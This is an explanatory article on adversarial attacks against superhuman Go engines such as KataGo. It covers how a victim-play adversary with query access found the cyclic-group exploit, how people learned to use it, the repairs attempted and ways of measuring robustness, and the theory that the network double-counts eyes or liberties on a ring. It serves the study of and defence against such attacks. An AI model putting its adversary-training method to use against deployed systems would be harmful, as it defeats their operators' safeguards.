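# Can exploits found against Go engines be fixed by general training, or only by targeted patches?

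## What is being repaired, and what would count as a repair?

Go engines are programs that play the board game Go, and the best have been stronger than any human since the late 2010s. Humans can no longer compete with a top engine on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, a course about a 2026 match between the leading human player and the strongest open-source engine. Because KataGo is so much stronger, Shin played with a two-stone handicap and extra time, and he won two of the three games.

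Engines of this class nevertheless lose to a strategy that is terrible Go. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it eventually won almost every game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same program loses even to amateurs. Such an attacker is called an adversary, and the engine it attacks, which stays fixed while the adversary trains, is called the victim. Most of the wins come from capturing a cyclic group, a large group of stones that connects back to itself in a ring, usually around enemy stones. The engine wrongly judges this group safe. People have since learned to use the method themselves. Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, described it in an August 2026 livestream as pretending to be an idiot, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

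A small, weak group of the adversary's stones sits inside the ring, and the defender only has to capture it in time. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that novices can easily learn this defence, which makes it odd that engines far above professional level have struggled to learn it. The ring is a blind spot, a kind of position that an engine systematically misjudges although it is superhuman in ordinary play. The dispute is over whether a general learner can come to understand such positions by itself, or whether people have to find and patch each blind spot.

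### The rules and terms of Go

In *The game of Go*, John Tromp and Bill Taylor reduce Go to ten short rules, and KataGo's developers trained it largely on a version of them. Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and takes its stones off the board.

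A group is a looser unit than a chain. It consists of stones of one colour that are connected, or that work together closely enough to live or die together. A group stays alive by having eyes, which are empty points or small empty areas that it encloses. If a group has only one eye and the opponent has filled every liberty outside it, the opponent can play into the eye as the last liberty and capture the whole group. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone played in either one alone would have no liberties. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, escape or capture its attackers, even while its stones are still on the board. Players usually leave dead stones there because capturing them would not change the result.

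When two enemy groups are locked together and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race, and whoever fills the other's liberties first wins. In the simplest races, a player can work out the winner by counting liberties, without imagining the moves. A group with nine liberties beats one with seven, whoever moves first. The cyclic attack ends in this kind of race, with the victim needing to capture the stones inside the ring before the adversary fills the ring's liberties.

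A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones on the board plus the empty points that border only its own colour. Human players first agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Tromp and Taylor's rules have no such step, so a hopeless enemy stone inside a player's territory stops the empty points around it from counting, and an engine that passes too early can lose a game it would otherwise have won. Wang and colleagues' first adversary won this way, before they found the ring.

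The last rule, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. It prevents endless loops, the shortest of which is ko, where two players could take turns capturing and recapturing a single stone forever. One later adversary depended on this rule. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, describes how KataGo gave this adversary two stones for no good reason and then could not recapture, because the recapture would have repeated a position.

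### How the engines learn and choose moves

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind published after AlphaGo. Its central component is a neural network that takes a board position and has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move. The value head estimates the chance of winning from that position.

The engine does not simply play the policy head's favourite. It runs a tree search, which starts at the current position and repeatedly walks down through possible continuations until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result feeds back into the averages of every position along the path. At each step of the walk, an AlphaZero-style search picks the move $a$ with the largest value of

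$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result found so far below move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy head's probability for that move, $N$ is the number of visits to the current position, $n(a)$ is the number of those visits that went to move $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability but few visits so far.

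Visits are the number of positions the search examines before each move, and more visits mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and well above the level of the best humans with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a later network becomes superhuman at only 64 visits.

Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but the same network guides it. If the value head rates a doomed ring of stones as safe in every position the search reaches, averaging thousands more such ratings won't correct the error. The error shows only when the search gets close to the capture, and by then it may be too late to save the stones. Wang and colleagues' adversary still won more than half its games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

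The network learns through self-play, in games against copies of itself, and needs no human games. After each batch of games, training pushes the policy head towards the moves the search chose and the value head towards the actual results. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. The weak point is coverage, since a kind of position that neither copy plays towards will rarely appear in the data.

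David Wu created KataGo and is still its main developer. He produced the first official repair and the leading theory of what goes wrong. He posts as lightvector on Go forums, as hexahedron on the Online-Go forum and as polytope on the discussion site LessWrong. Sponsors, including the trading firm Jane Street, helped with the early training runs. The current run uses volunteers' computers, and KataGo's training site reported in September 2026 that it had moved to new models built on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

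KataGo was not purely self-taught, because Wu also gave its network several facts about the board that ordinary code works out in advance. One concerns ladders, chases in which a chain under attack gains a liberty and loses it again at every step, often all the way across the board. Earlier engines were known to have trouble with ladders, since whether one works can depend on a single stone far away. KataGo's code therefore reads ladders out and marks the stones they would catch. Wang and colleagues credit Wu's changes to the AlphaZero method with protecting KataGo from some known weaknesses.

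### From patches to general training

People were already fixing blind spots in Go engines before anyone trained an adversary, and they used more than one method. The repairs tried or proposed since 2022 differ in how much a person has to know about the weakness in advance.

| Repair | What people supply | What the network must still learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rule | The situation and the right response | Nothing |
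| Hand-written input | A fact about the board, computed by code | What that fact means for good play |
| Seeded positions | Examples of the troublesome positions | How to judge and play them |
| Iterated adversarial training | A procedure that searches for attacks | What the attacks have in common, and the answer to them |
| New architecture, or new training opponents | A different learner, or a different source of games | Everything, the weakness included |

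A hand-written rule overrides the engine's choice of move in a specified situation. To prevent premature passing, Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that lets the engine pass only when all its legal moves lie inside territory it cannot lose. The rule does not change the network, which is no better at judging when to pass.

A hand-written input helps only if the network uses it, and the network may not. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and it has played under superko throughout its training, but it still gave away the two stones. Tseng and colleagues find this strange, especially because giving them away would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule.

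Seeded positions are chosen board positions from which some self-play games start, so that they appear often enough in training for the engine to learn from them. Wu adopted this repair for KataGo in December 2022. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he called it a very early experiment to see whether adding a tiny percentage of ring positions would "force the net to learn it". *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attackers' project page, puts the share at about 0.1% of self-play games.

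Seeding has features of both a patch and general training. If general training means learning that uses no knowledge of the particular weakness, seeding doesn't qualify, because Wu could choose the positions only after an adversary had exposed the weakness. The method also does nothing for weaknesses that nobody has found. But seeding adds no rule about rings to the code. The network has to learn to judge them by the same process that taught it everything else, and human players also improve by studying chosen problems. It is more useful to ask whether an engine trained on some rings can correctly judge rings of other sizes and shapes than to settle which label applies.

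Even the more general methods drew on some knowledge of the weakness. Iterated adversarial training alternates between rounds in which an adversary learns to beat the victim and rounds in which the victim learns to beat that adversary. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly because it needs no knowledge of Go, but they started it from the existing adversary, which already used the cyclic attack. They also trained an engine with a different architecture from scratch, with no seeded rings in its self-play, but they chose that experiment because of a theory about why engines misjudge rings. "Patch" and "general training" are therefore two ends of a scale, and an argument about which of them works has to specify how much knowledge of the weakness was used and at what point.

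### What would count as success

To meet the lowest bar, a repaired engine must beat a fixed attack, meaning an adversary that used to beat it and has not changed since the repair. This has some value because most people who use an exploit will copy a known one. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources compared with mounting it.

An adaptive attack trains further against the repaired victim. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified defences do not yet make models secure, shows why such attacks matter through the history of image classifiers. Attackers first fooled classifiers by altering an image in a single step, and developers responded by training on altered images. Attackers then turned to multi-step methods. Developers countered with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first, but later attacks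 broke that too. Each defence was built against known attacks, so attackers only had to find one it did not cover.

In Go, the adaptive attacker has what both research teams call gray-box access. It can feed any position to the victim's network and see the output, but it cannot read the network's weights. This is realistic for open-source software, since anyone can run a copy of KataGo for as long as they like. During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

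A program that beats KataGo might just be better at Go, so a win alone doesn't show that it has found an exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore check whether ordinary players, whom KataGo beats, can beat the program. If they can, its wins over KataGo point to a specific fault in KataGo.

One successful attack proves that a repair has failed, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the repair works, because the attacker may have trained too briefly or got stuck. Tseng and colleagues accept this and define robustness in three ways, and an attack can disprove a claim of robustness under any of them.

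Tseng and colleagues call the first of these "human robustness". Suppose an all-knowing observer watches the engine play and can, at any moment, hand some of the engine's decisions to a human of ordinary skill, a standard they borrow from patent law. The human has no hindsight and does not know what the observer knows. The engine is not human-robust if, at some moments, this human would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses. "Intentionally" excludes beginners who do better than the engine for a bad reason. Some rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but happens to remove material that an adversary might use later, and they would stop once they improved. "Substantially better" means a win instead of a loss, the simplest measure in Go.

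The definition has to name a set of opponents, because no machine could pass against every possible opponent. One might, for instance, resign as soon as it detected a human player but play on against a machine. None of the defended engines tested passed even the weakest version of the definition when the set was limited to opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing. An amateur can defend correctly against the cyclic attacks virtually every time, by capturing the stones inside the ring.

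Their second definition puts a price on the attack. For an engine $\pi$ with a set amount of computing per move, robustness at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\text{training cost of an adversary that beats } \pi \text{ at least } 1-p \text{ of the time}\}$$

where the adversary may use no more computing per move than $\pi$ does. At $p = 0.1$ the adversary must win nine games in ten. At $p = 0.5$ it need only break even, and there the price can never exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, since a copy of $\pi$ would win half the games. That makes the engine's own training cost a natural yardstick. KataGo's 2022 network took about 21,700 days of work on a V100, a data-centre chip, and the original adversary about 2,200, or roughly a tenth. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments only ever show that the true price is at most so much. It is also the price of discovery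 alone. Once a strategy is known and simple enough for a person to follow, using it costs next to nothing.

The third definition, which the paper calls more speculative, concerns whether the engine can overcome the attack by searching more. It measures how fast the engine's win rate against the adversary rises as its search gets more visits. The comparison is how fast its win rate rises against a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the engine is failing to use that search to catch its own mistakes.

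An engine can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. The adversary that won after KataGo gave it two stones was much weaker when KataGo searched longer, so KataGo did fairly well by the third standard. KataGo failed by the first, because a human would not have given the stones away.

None of the three accounts for how much a repair weakens ordinary play, which developers have to care about. Tseng and colleagues wanted robustness above all, so they gave 18% of the victim's training games to the adversary and accepted some loss of general strength. Wu, whose users want the strongest possible engine, kept seeded positions to a few tenths of a percent.

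## How was the weakness found, and how does the attack win?

Before anyone had trained an adversary, Wu knew that Go engines misjudge rings. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalled testing several engines in about 2020 or 2021, when people first noticed the problem, and finding the same misjudgement in all of them. But large rings seldom arise in ordinary play, and nobody knew a reliable way to create one. Wang and colleagues had not heard of the weakness when they began. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they used a learning program to search for flaws in it.

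### Training the adversary

The adversary trains with AlphaZero's method, except that it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, a setup called victim-play. Its network trains only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The tree search had to change too. An engine in self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy. KataGo plays nothing like the adversary, so the adversary's search consults both networks. Where the adversary is to move, the search chooses in the usual AlphaZero way. Where KataGo is to move in a position $s$, the search feeds $s$ to KataGo's network and draws a reply $a$ at random from the policy head's probabilities:

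$$a \sim P_{\text{victim}}(a \mid s)$$

The averages that guide the search include only the results of finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, the only positions its network has trained on. Gray-box access is enough for all of this.

A search like this favours moves that work against KataGo in particular. A move that any sensible player would punish can still score well if KataGo's policy head gives the punishing reply almost no probability.

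The policy head predicts how KataGo would play without search, so the adversary underestimates KataGo when it does search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that models KataGo more faithfully by running its full search at each of its simulated turns. That multiplies the compute needed by KataGo's number of visits, so they used the policy-head version for training.

The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of the time, and it started from random weights. A random player loses almost every game against a strong engine, which makes it hard to learn how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against 28 opponents of increasing strength. The first 10 were older KataGo networks playing without search, starting with an early, weak one. The other 18 were all the 2022 network, first without search and then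 with increasing amounts of it, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary moved to the next opponent once it was winning more than half its games, or three quarters once KataGo was searching. All 28 opponents had the rule against premature passing, because the team's first adversary had already won by exploiting such passes.

The adversary learned to use rings on its own, partway through training. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, reviewed sample games from throughout training and found no consistent strategy in the early wins. At around 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo's 2022 network without search by luring it into building a huge group with few liberties, amid many single stones that KataGo could have captured. Some of these groups were rings, but most were not, and the tactic almost never worked when KataGo had 4,096 visits. From about 270 million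 steps, the adversary relied mostly on rings. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set traps that became inescapable several moves before the capture.

### One game, move by move

In FAR AI's *Game analysis*, Pelrine comments on a game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White was a late version of the adversary, but not the final one.

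White opened so badly that by move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human in Black's place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began a tactic that appears consistently in the adversary's games. It made a small group in one quarter of the board, in a "square four" shape that players would normally judge dead. Elsewhere White played close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and Black took the centre. The team suspects that this helps the attack later, because KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it leaves many of White's moves there unanswered.

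At move 74 White began to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, Black's stones around them joined into a ring, while White slowly surrounded the ring from outside and cut it off from the rest of Black's position. Until move 189 Black could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo didn't, and after White's move 189 Black could no longer save the ring. The game lasted another 109 moves and White won by 83.5 points.

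In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. In another game that FAR AI describes, KataGo, playing with 4,096 visits, put its chances at 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250 and above 99% on move 254. The estimate then fell below 1%, recovered to 99% and fell again, all within seven moves, before the adversary captured the ring on move 273. These swings occurred during a ko fight, and the adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly.

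### How often it wins

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in all its main matches. Wang and colleagues tested it against KataGo both with and without the passing rule, to make sure it wasn't exploiting a side effect of the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
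| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about twelve points either way. Even a much lower rate would be remarkable, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary gives away most of the board to build its ring, so if the capture fails, it has nothing else to win with. In the sample of games at 4,096 visits on FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* page, it won by up to 133.5 points and lost twice, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It wins only on boards of at least 12×12, the only sizes on which it builds rings.

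The adversary's win rates probably understate how often KataGo misjudges the ring, because KataGo can win without detecting the danger. Pelrine examined ten of the adversary's losses and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or a move later but failed to. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, but mostly with moves that would also have been a normal way to finish off a won game.

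More search does help KataGo. Pelrine took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But those games were against an earlier version of the adversary, and further training against stronger opponents made its trap harder to detect. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of 25 wins by the earlier version, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 wins by the final version over KataGo with 10 million visits. KataGo therefore has to look further ahead to see the danger in time. Wang and colleagues then took five last-chance positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, and found that it picked a losing move in all five even with 1 billion.

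Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, using a lower bound for KataGo's compute. A later estimate put it at about a tenth. The adversary needed fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but much of its compute went to running KataGo's search during the last stages of training. An earlier version of the adversary, with little more than half the training, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

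The adversary is a very weak Go player, although it had a tenth of KataGo's training, which might have been enough to produce a decent one. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it had a rank of about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games. Amateur ranks run from around 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards, so 17 kyu is a novice's rank. These games may understate the adversary's strength, because its search predicted KataGo's replies even though its opponents were human, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have helped it much.

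### Other engines

The adversary also occasionally beat engines it had never trained against. FAR AI's *Transfer* page covers matches against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman open-source engines. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000.

These win rates are small, but they are hard to explain without a shared weakness. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against such engines. One of the researchers behind the attack made a similar comparison in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 explainer. Someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players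 in the world, but this adversary loses to a weak amateur.

In the same comments Wu explained why the rates were so low. He had tested both engines, and a third called MiniGo, on positions with rings, and all three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo does. The engines differ in how they play before the ring exists. Each has its own preferences among moves that look about equally good, and these can happen to make the ring easier or harder to build. Wu thought it mattered more that the adversary had optimised its play against KataGo and had not trained against the other engines. He expected an adversary trained against either of them to win consistently.

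Other results fit this explanation. During the matches, the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo kept making moves it had not predicted. The adversary also does poorly against the earliest KataGo network it trained on. Pelrine guesses that this weak network also fails to detect the trap, but plays so many needless defensive moves when it is ahead that some of them save the ring by accident.

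### People using the attack

Pelrine then learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, and played it without computer help. According to FAR AI's *Human games* page, he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network was a new one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and it was at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that had no connection with the team and was then the strongest on the server. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

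In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had his small inside group ready by move 36. By move 95 he had reached a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap and complete the ring. KataGo's mistake was to neglect the ring afterwards. Pelrine had surrounded it by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before the game begins. With a nine-stone handicap, a human professional would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many defects at move 141, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured key stones. The bot did neither and resigned at move 227.

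Whether a human really beat the engines is debatable. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that Pelrine had carried out a strategy discovered by a KataGo-style program, which used 7 to 14% of the compute it took to train KataGo. The explainer's author replied that chess players prepare with computers too, and that if someone beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with a refutation a computer had found, we would still say they had won. The commenter answered that if the player could query a simulator of Carlsen millions of times, it would be "pretty borderline" whose win it was.

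The commenter has a point about the discovery, since players had been using KataGo since 2019 and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before their program did. But carrying out the attack takes only ordinary Go skill and some instruction. In an interview reported in PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*, Pelrine called the strategy "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn. According to the explainer, the player makes a small group in the engine's territory, lets the engine surround it, loosely surrounds the engine's stones in turn, and starts filling their liberties. The player should start this capturing race even though it may look hopeless on a count of liberties, because the engine will keep playing elsewhere.

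Other people have learned the attack. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, is about a video in which the Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrates it. A poster in RobertJasiek's thread mentions a 5-kyu player, about ten ranks below Pelrine, who reported success with it. Gleave and colleagues note that players have also used it to beat two more engines, Sai and FineArt. None of these players needs the adversary's exact move sequences, so a repair that only recognised those sequences would stop the adversary but leave the engines open to people.

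## Why do the engines misjudge groups that form a ring?

The leading explanation comes from David Wu, who thinks the network adds up a group's liberties and eyes by passing running totals along its stones. On a ring, these totals would keep going round and count the same liberties and eyes several times, so a doomed ring would look safe. Wu admits that he hasn't proved this, and some parts of the hypothesis have much better evidence than others.

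### How information crosses the board

The hypothesis is about convolutional networks, which Go programmers adopted from image recognition. KataGo has since moved to transformers, so what follows describes its earlier networks.

A convolutional network processes the board in dozens of layers. Each layer computes a set of numbers for every point from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information therefore moves at most one point per layer and needs 18 layers to cross the board. Some of KataGo's layers also take averages over the whole board, which partly gets around this limit, but an average doesn't record which stones connect to which.

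Whether a stone lives can depend on an eye at the far end of its group, so the network has to carry that information along the group. Wu compares the process to a game of telephone. He guesses that the network uses some of its numbers to keep running totals, one for each direction. If a total of three liberties reached a stone from the east, and the stone had one liberty of its own, it would pass four on to the west. Enemy stones would not pass the total on.

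This gives the right answer for a line of stones, or for any shape that branches without forming a loop, because only one route connects any two stones and each liberty reaches each stone once. On a ring, two routes connect them and both continue around the loop, so the same liberty can reach a stone repeatedly.

### The same liberties on a line and on a ring

Suppose sixteen stones in a straight line have five liberties in total, with enemy stones on all the other points next to them. The line consists of four stretches of four stones, A, B, C and D, with 2, 1, 0 and 2 liberties, and no liberty touches more than one stretch. If the same stones are bent into a square ring, so that D also touches A, and the liberties stay as they were, the group still has five.

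Write $\ell(i)$ for the liberties of stretch $i$, $f_t(i)$ for the total that has reached it from the stretch before it after $t$ steps, and $b_t(i)$ for the total that has reached it from the stretch after it. Both totals start at zero, and each step updates them:

$$f_{t+1}(i) = f_t(i-1) + \ell(i-1), \qquad b_{t+1}(i) = b_t(i+1) + \ell(i+1)$$

The count at stretch $i$ is $\ell(i) + f_t(i) + b_t(i)$. On the line, nothing arrives at A from before it or at D from after it, but on the ring, D comes before A. The running totals at B are then as follows.

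| Step | Line: from A's side | Line: from C's side | Line: count at B | Ring: from A's side | Ring: from C's side | Ring: count at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 21 |

On the line, the count reaches five at step 2 and stays there. On the ring, D's two liberties reach B from both sides at step 2, so the count includes them twice. By step 4, B's own liberty has returned to it from both directions, and every further lap adds ten. In a capturing race against an enemy group with seven liberties, this ring loses by two moves, but a count of eleven would make it look like an easy win.

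The example only illustrates the hypothesis, and nobody has read these numbers out of a network. A real network has a fixed number of layers and may limit large totals, so the count might not keep growing. But the error begins as soon as the two streams have passed each other on the far side of the ring, so it doesn't depend on many laps.

To count a ring correctly, the network would have to track where each part of a total came from, or which part of the ring it had already covered. Wu expects such a method to use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn.

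### What the network may really be counting

Miscounting liberties can't fully explain KataGo's mistake. Wu's original KataGo paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), says that ordinary code marks stones with one, two or three liberties in the network's input. The network has to work out only larger counts for itself. If the ring is a single chain with two liberties left, the input already includes the correct count, so a network that still rates the ring as safe must be making some other mistake.

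One of Wu's two candidates is what he calls fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. He describes both candidates in the comments on *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, a study of Leela Zero's network. A group with two literal liberties has three fighting liberties if the opponent must first make a protective move before filling one of them. This number can differ from one opposing group to another, and a ko can make it uncertain, so Wu doubts that networks compute it by any clean rule. Leela Zero sometimes failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. Wu thinks such failures suggest that the network uses many rules of thumb that nearly always work.

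The network may instead be counting eyes twice, which would do more damage than double counting liberties. A group with one eye can die, but if the network counts that eye twice, it will treat the group as having the two eyes that make a group safe. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes live almost regardless of what surrounds them, so the network should confidently predict that the ring will live. An inflated liberty count would have less consistent effects, because even a group with many liberties dies if it has no eyes and the enemy groups around it are all alive. Wu therefore advised researchers to look for the miscount in eyes first.

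Double counting alone would also cause errors in only one direction, making rings look safer than they are. In the Online-Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one poster argues that the network errs in both directions about rings, judging wins as losses and losses as wins, because it never learned the concept. If so, the worked example is too simple. Wu calls his own short version an oversimplification.

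### Why training leaves the fault in place

Nearly every living group contains small rings, since the stones around a one-point eye form one, but these cause no trouble. A one-point eye and all the points around it fit into the three-by-three square that a single layer can process at once, so the network can recognise the shape directly, without adding up totals along it. Small rings are also extremely common in training games, and the network has to recognise them to count eyes.

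Wu estimates that large rings in danger arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. He says a notable case appears in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Even when a large ring does arise, the faulty method often gives the right result. In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu points out that many rings have enough liberties or eyes to live anyway. A ring can also live with eyes that would be false in other groups. An eye is "false" if the stones around it depend on it for their connection, because the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye in. On a ring, those stones may also connect the long way round, so the owner may not have to fill it. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon.

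Training therefore does little to push the network toward the better method. Suppose rings matter in one game in a thousand, every game contributes equally to the network's total error, and a correct method would halve the error in games with rings. The total would fall by 0.05%. A refinement that cut the error by 0.1% in every game would reduce the total by twice as much, and the two would compete for the same network capacity. These figures are invented, but they show how a network can keep improving for years without fixing its judgement of rings.

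### Evidence from edited positions

Wu's main evidence comes from changing a position slightly and checking how the network's predictions change. One output of KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. KataGo doesn't use this output to choose moves, but it shows whether the network expects each group to survive, which a single estimate of the chance of winning does not.

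In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu reports that across many positions the large error appears when he adds the connection that closes the ring. It doesn't appear when he only surrounds one or more groups. In some of his examples, an enemy cut breaks the ring but the inner group stays surrounded, and the network judges these positions correctly. The error doesn't depend on whether the surrounded stones are alive or dead, as long as the change doesn't affect who wins the capturing race. It also doesn't depend on whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the stones inside.

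These edits answer an early objection that a faulty liberty count couldn't fully explain the errors, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his view, because if the network handles inner liberties well when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one, the ring must be what matters.

Wang and colleagues made similar edits. In a simple position they built by hand, they swapped the colours of two adjacent stones. This broke the ring but did not change the score, the best next moves, or the liberties or fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards very differently. The same happened with a position from a real game between a team member and KataGo, where changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and moved the score by at most a point.

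However, KataGo still misjudged the ring in some of the adversary's games where one stone was missing from it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network already treats such a shape as a ring. This would make sense if the totals also pass between stones that aren't yet connected but easily could be, since players count such stones as one group too.

The edits are strong evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, but they don't establish that double counting is the cause. A different shortcut could produce the same results. One poster in the Online-Go thread suspected that KataGo treats the stones inside the ring as dead. Wu's examples rule out the simplest form of this idea, because the network correctly judges surrounded stones when the group around them is cut. But it could still be treating stones as dead when they are inside one unbroken enemy group. To separate the two explanations,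 someone would have to keep the ring closed, vary its eyes and liberties one at a time, and check whether the errors follow the pattern that double counting predicts.

A convolutional network can acquire this error without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained one on a million games between strong human players and tested its ownership predictions on 24 of the adversary's games. On their measure, an undecided prediction scores 1 and complete confidence in the wrong owner scores 4. The network scored 2.58, so it was mostly giving captured rings to the wrong side, while a network that mixed in transformer layers scored 1.07. Self-play may still contribute to the weakness in KataGo.

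### Evidence from inside the network

RobertJasiek asked Wu how he could know any of this without having examined a network's internals. "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu answered, but he had some direct evidence that information about eyes spreads step by step. Years earlier, he had trained many small networks with too few layers for information to cross the whole board. When a large chain had one or two eyes, he could see how far along the chain they affected the ownership prediction. Beyond a certain distance, the network no longer predicted that stones in the same chain would definitely live.

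This is good evidence that information about an eye has to travel along the stones. It doesn't show whether the network adds up totals on the way, or what happens when those totals meet on the far side of a ring. A colleague of Wu's also looked at the activations inside a KataGo network (the numbers its layers produce) but did not publish the work.

Wang and colleagues compared activations in nine versions of KataGo's network, centred on the 2022 network that the adversary had trained against. The last two versions had trained on seeded ring positions. On a real-game position with a ring, all nine produced similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent version's activations gradually diverged from the 2022 network's, and the difference was large from around layers 21 and 22. Seeding had evidently changed the later layers much more than the early ones. This fits the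 hypothesis, since a total needs many layers to get round a large ring, but it also fits almost any theory in which the network has to take in a large part of the board.

The clearest difference was in layer 26, which has 256 channels that each hold one number for every point on the board. In two or three of these channels, the 2022 network and the latest seeded one differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the team compared a ring with a broken ring within the 2022 network. As a control, the team moved a stone that didn't affect the ring in a position where the ring was already broken, and saw nothing unusual in these channels.

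Board-wide differences don't look much like totals running along a group. They might even result from the error, since the network gives very different estimates of who is winning with and without the ring. Another pair of positions is some evidence against that reading, because the same channels still differed, though more faintly, when the ring was safe and KataGo was winning either way. Wang and colleagues conclude that the channels may not be the root cause, because the networks begin to diverge several layers earlier, but they think the channels would be a good place to look further or to intervene. All of this comes from three pairs of positions with a ring and one control pair.

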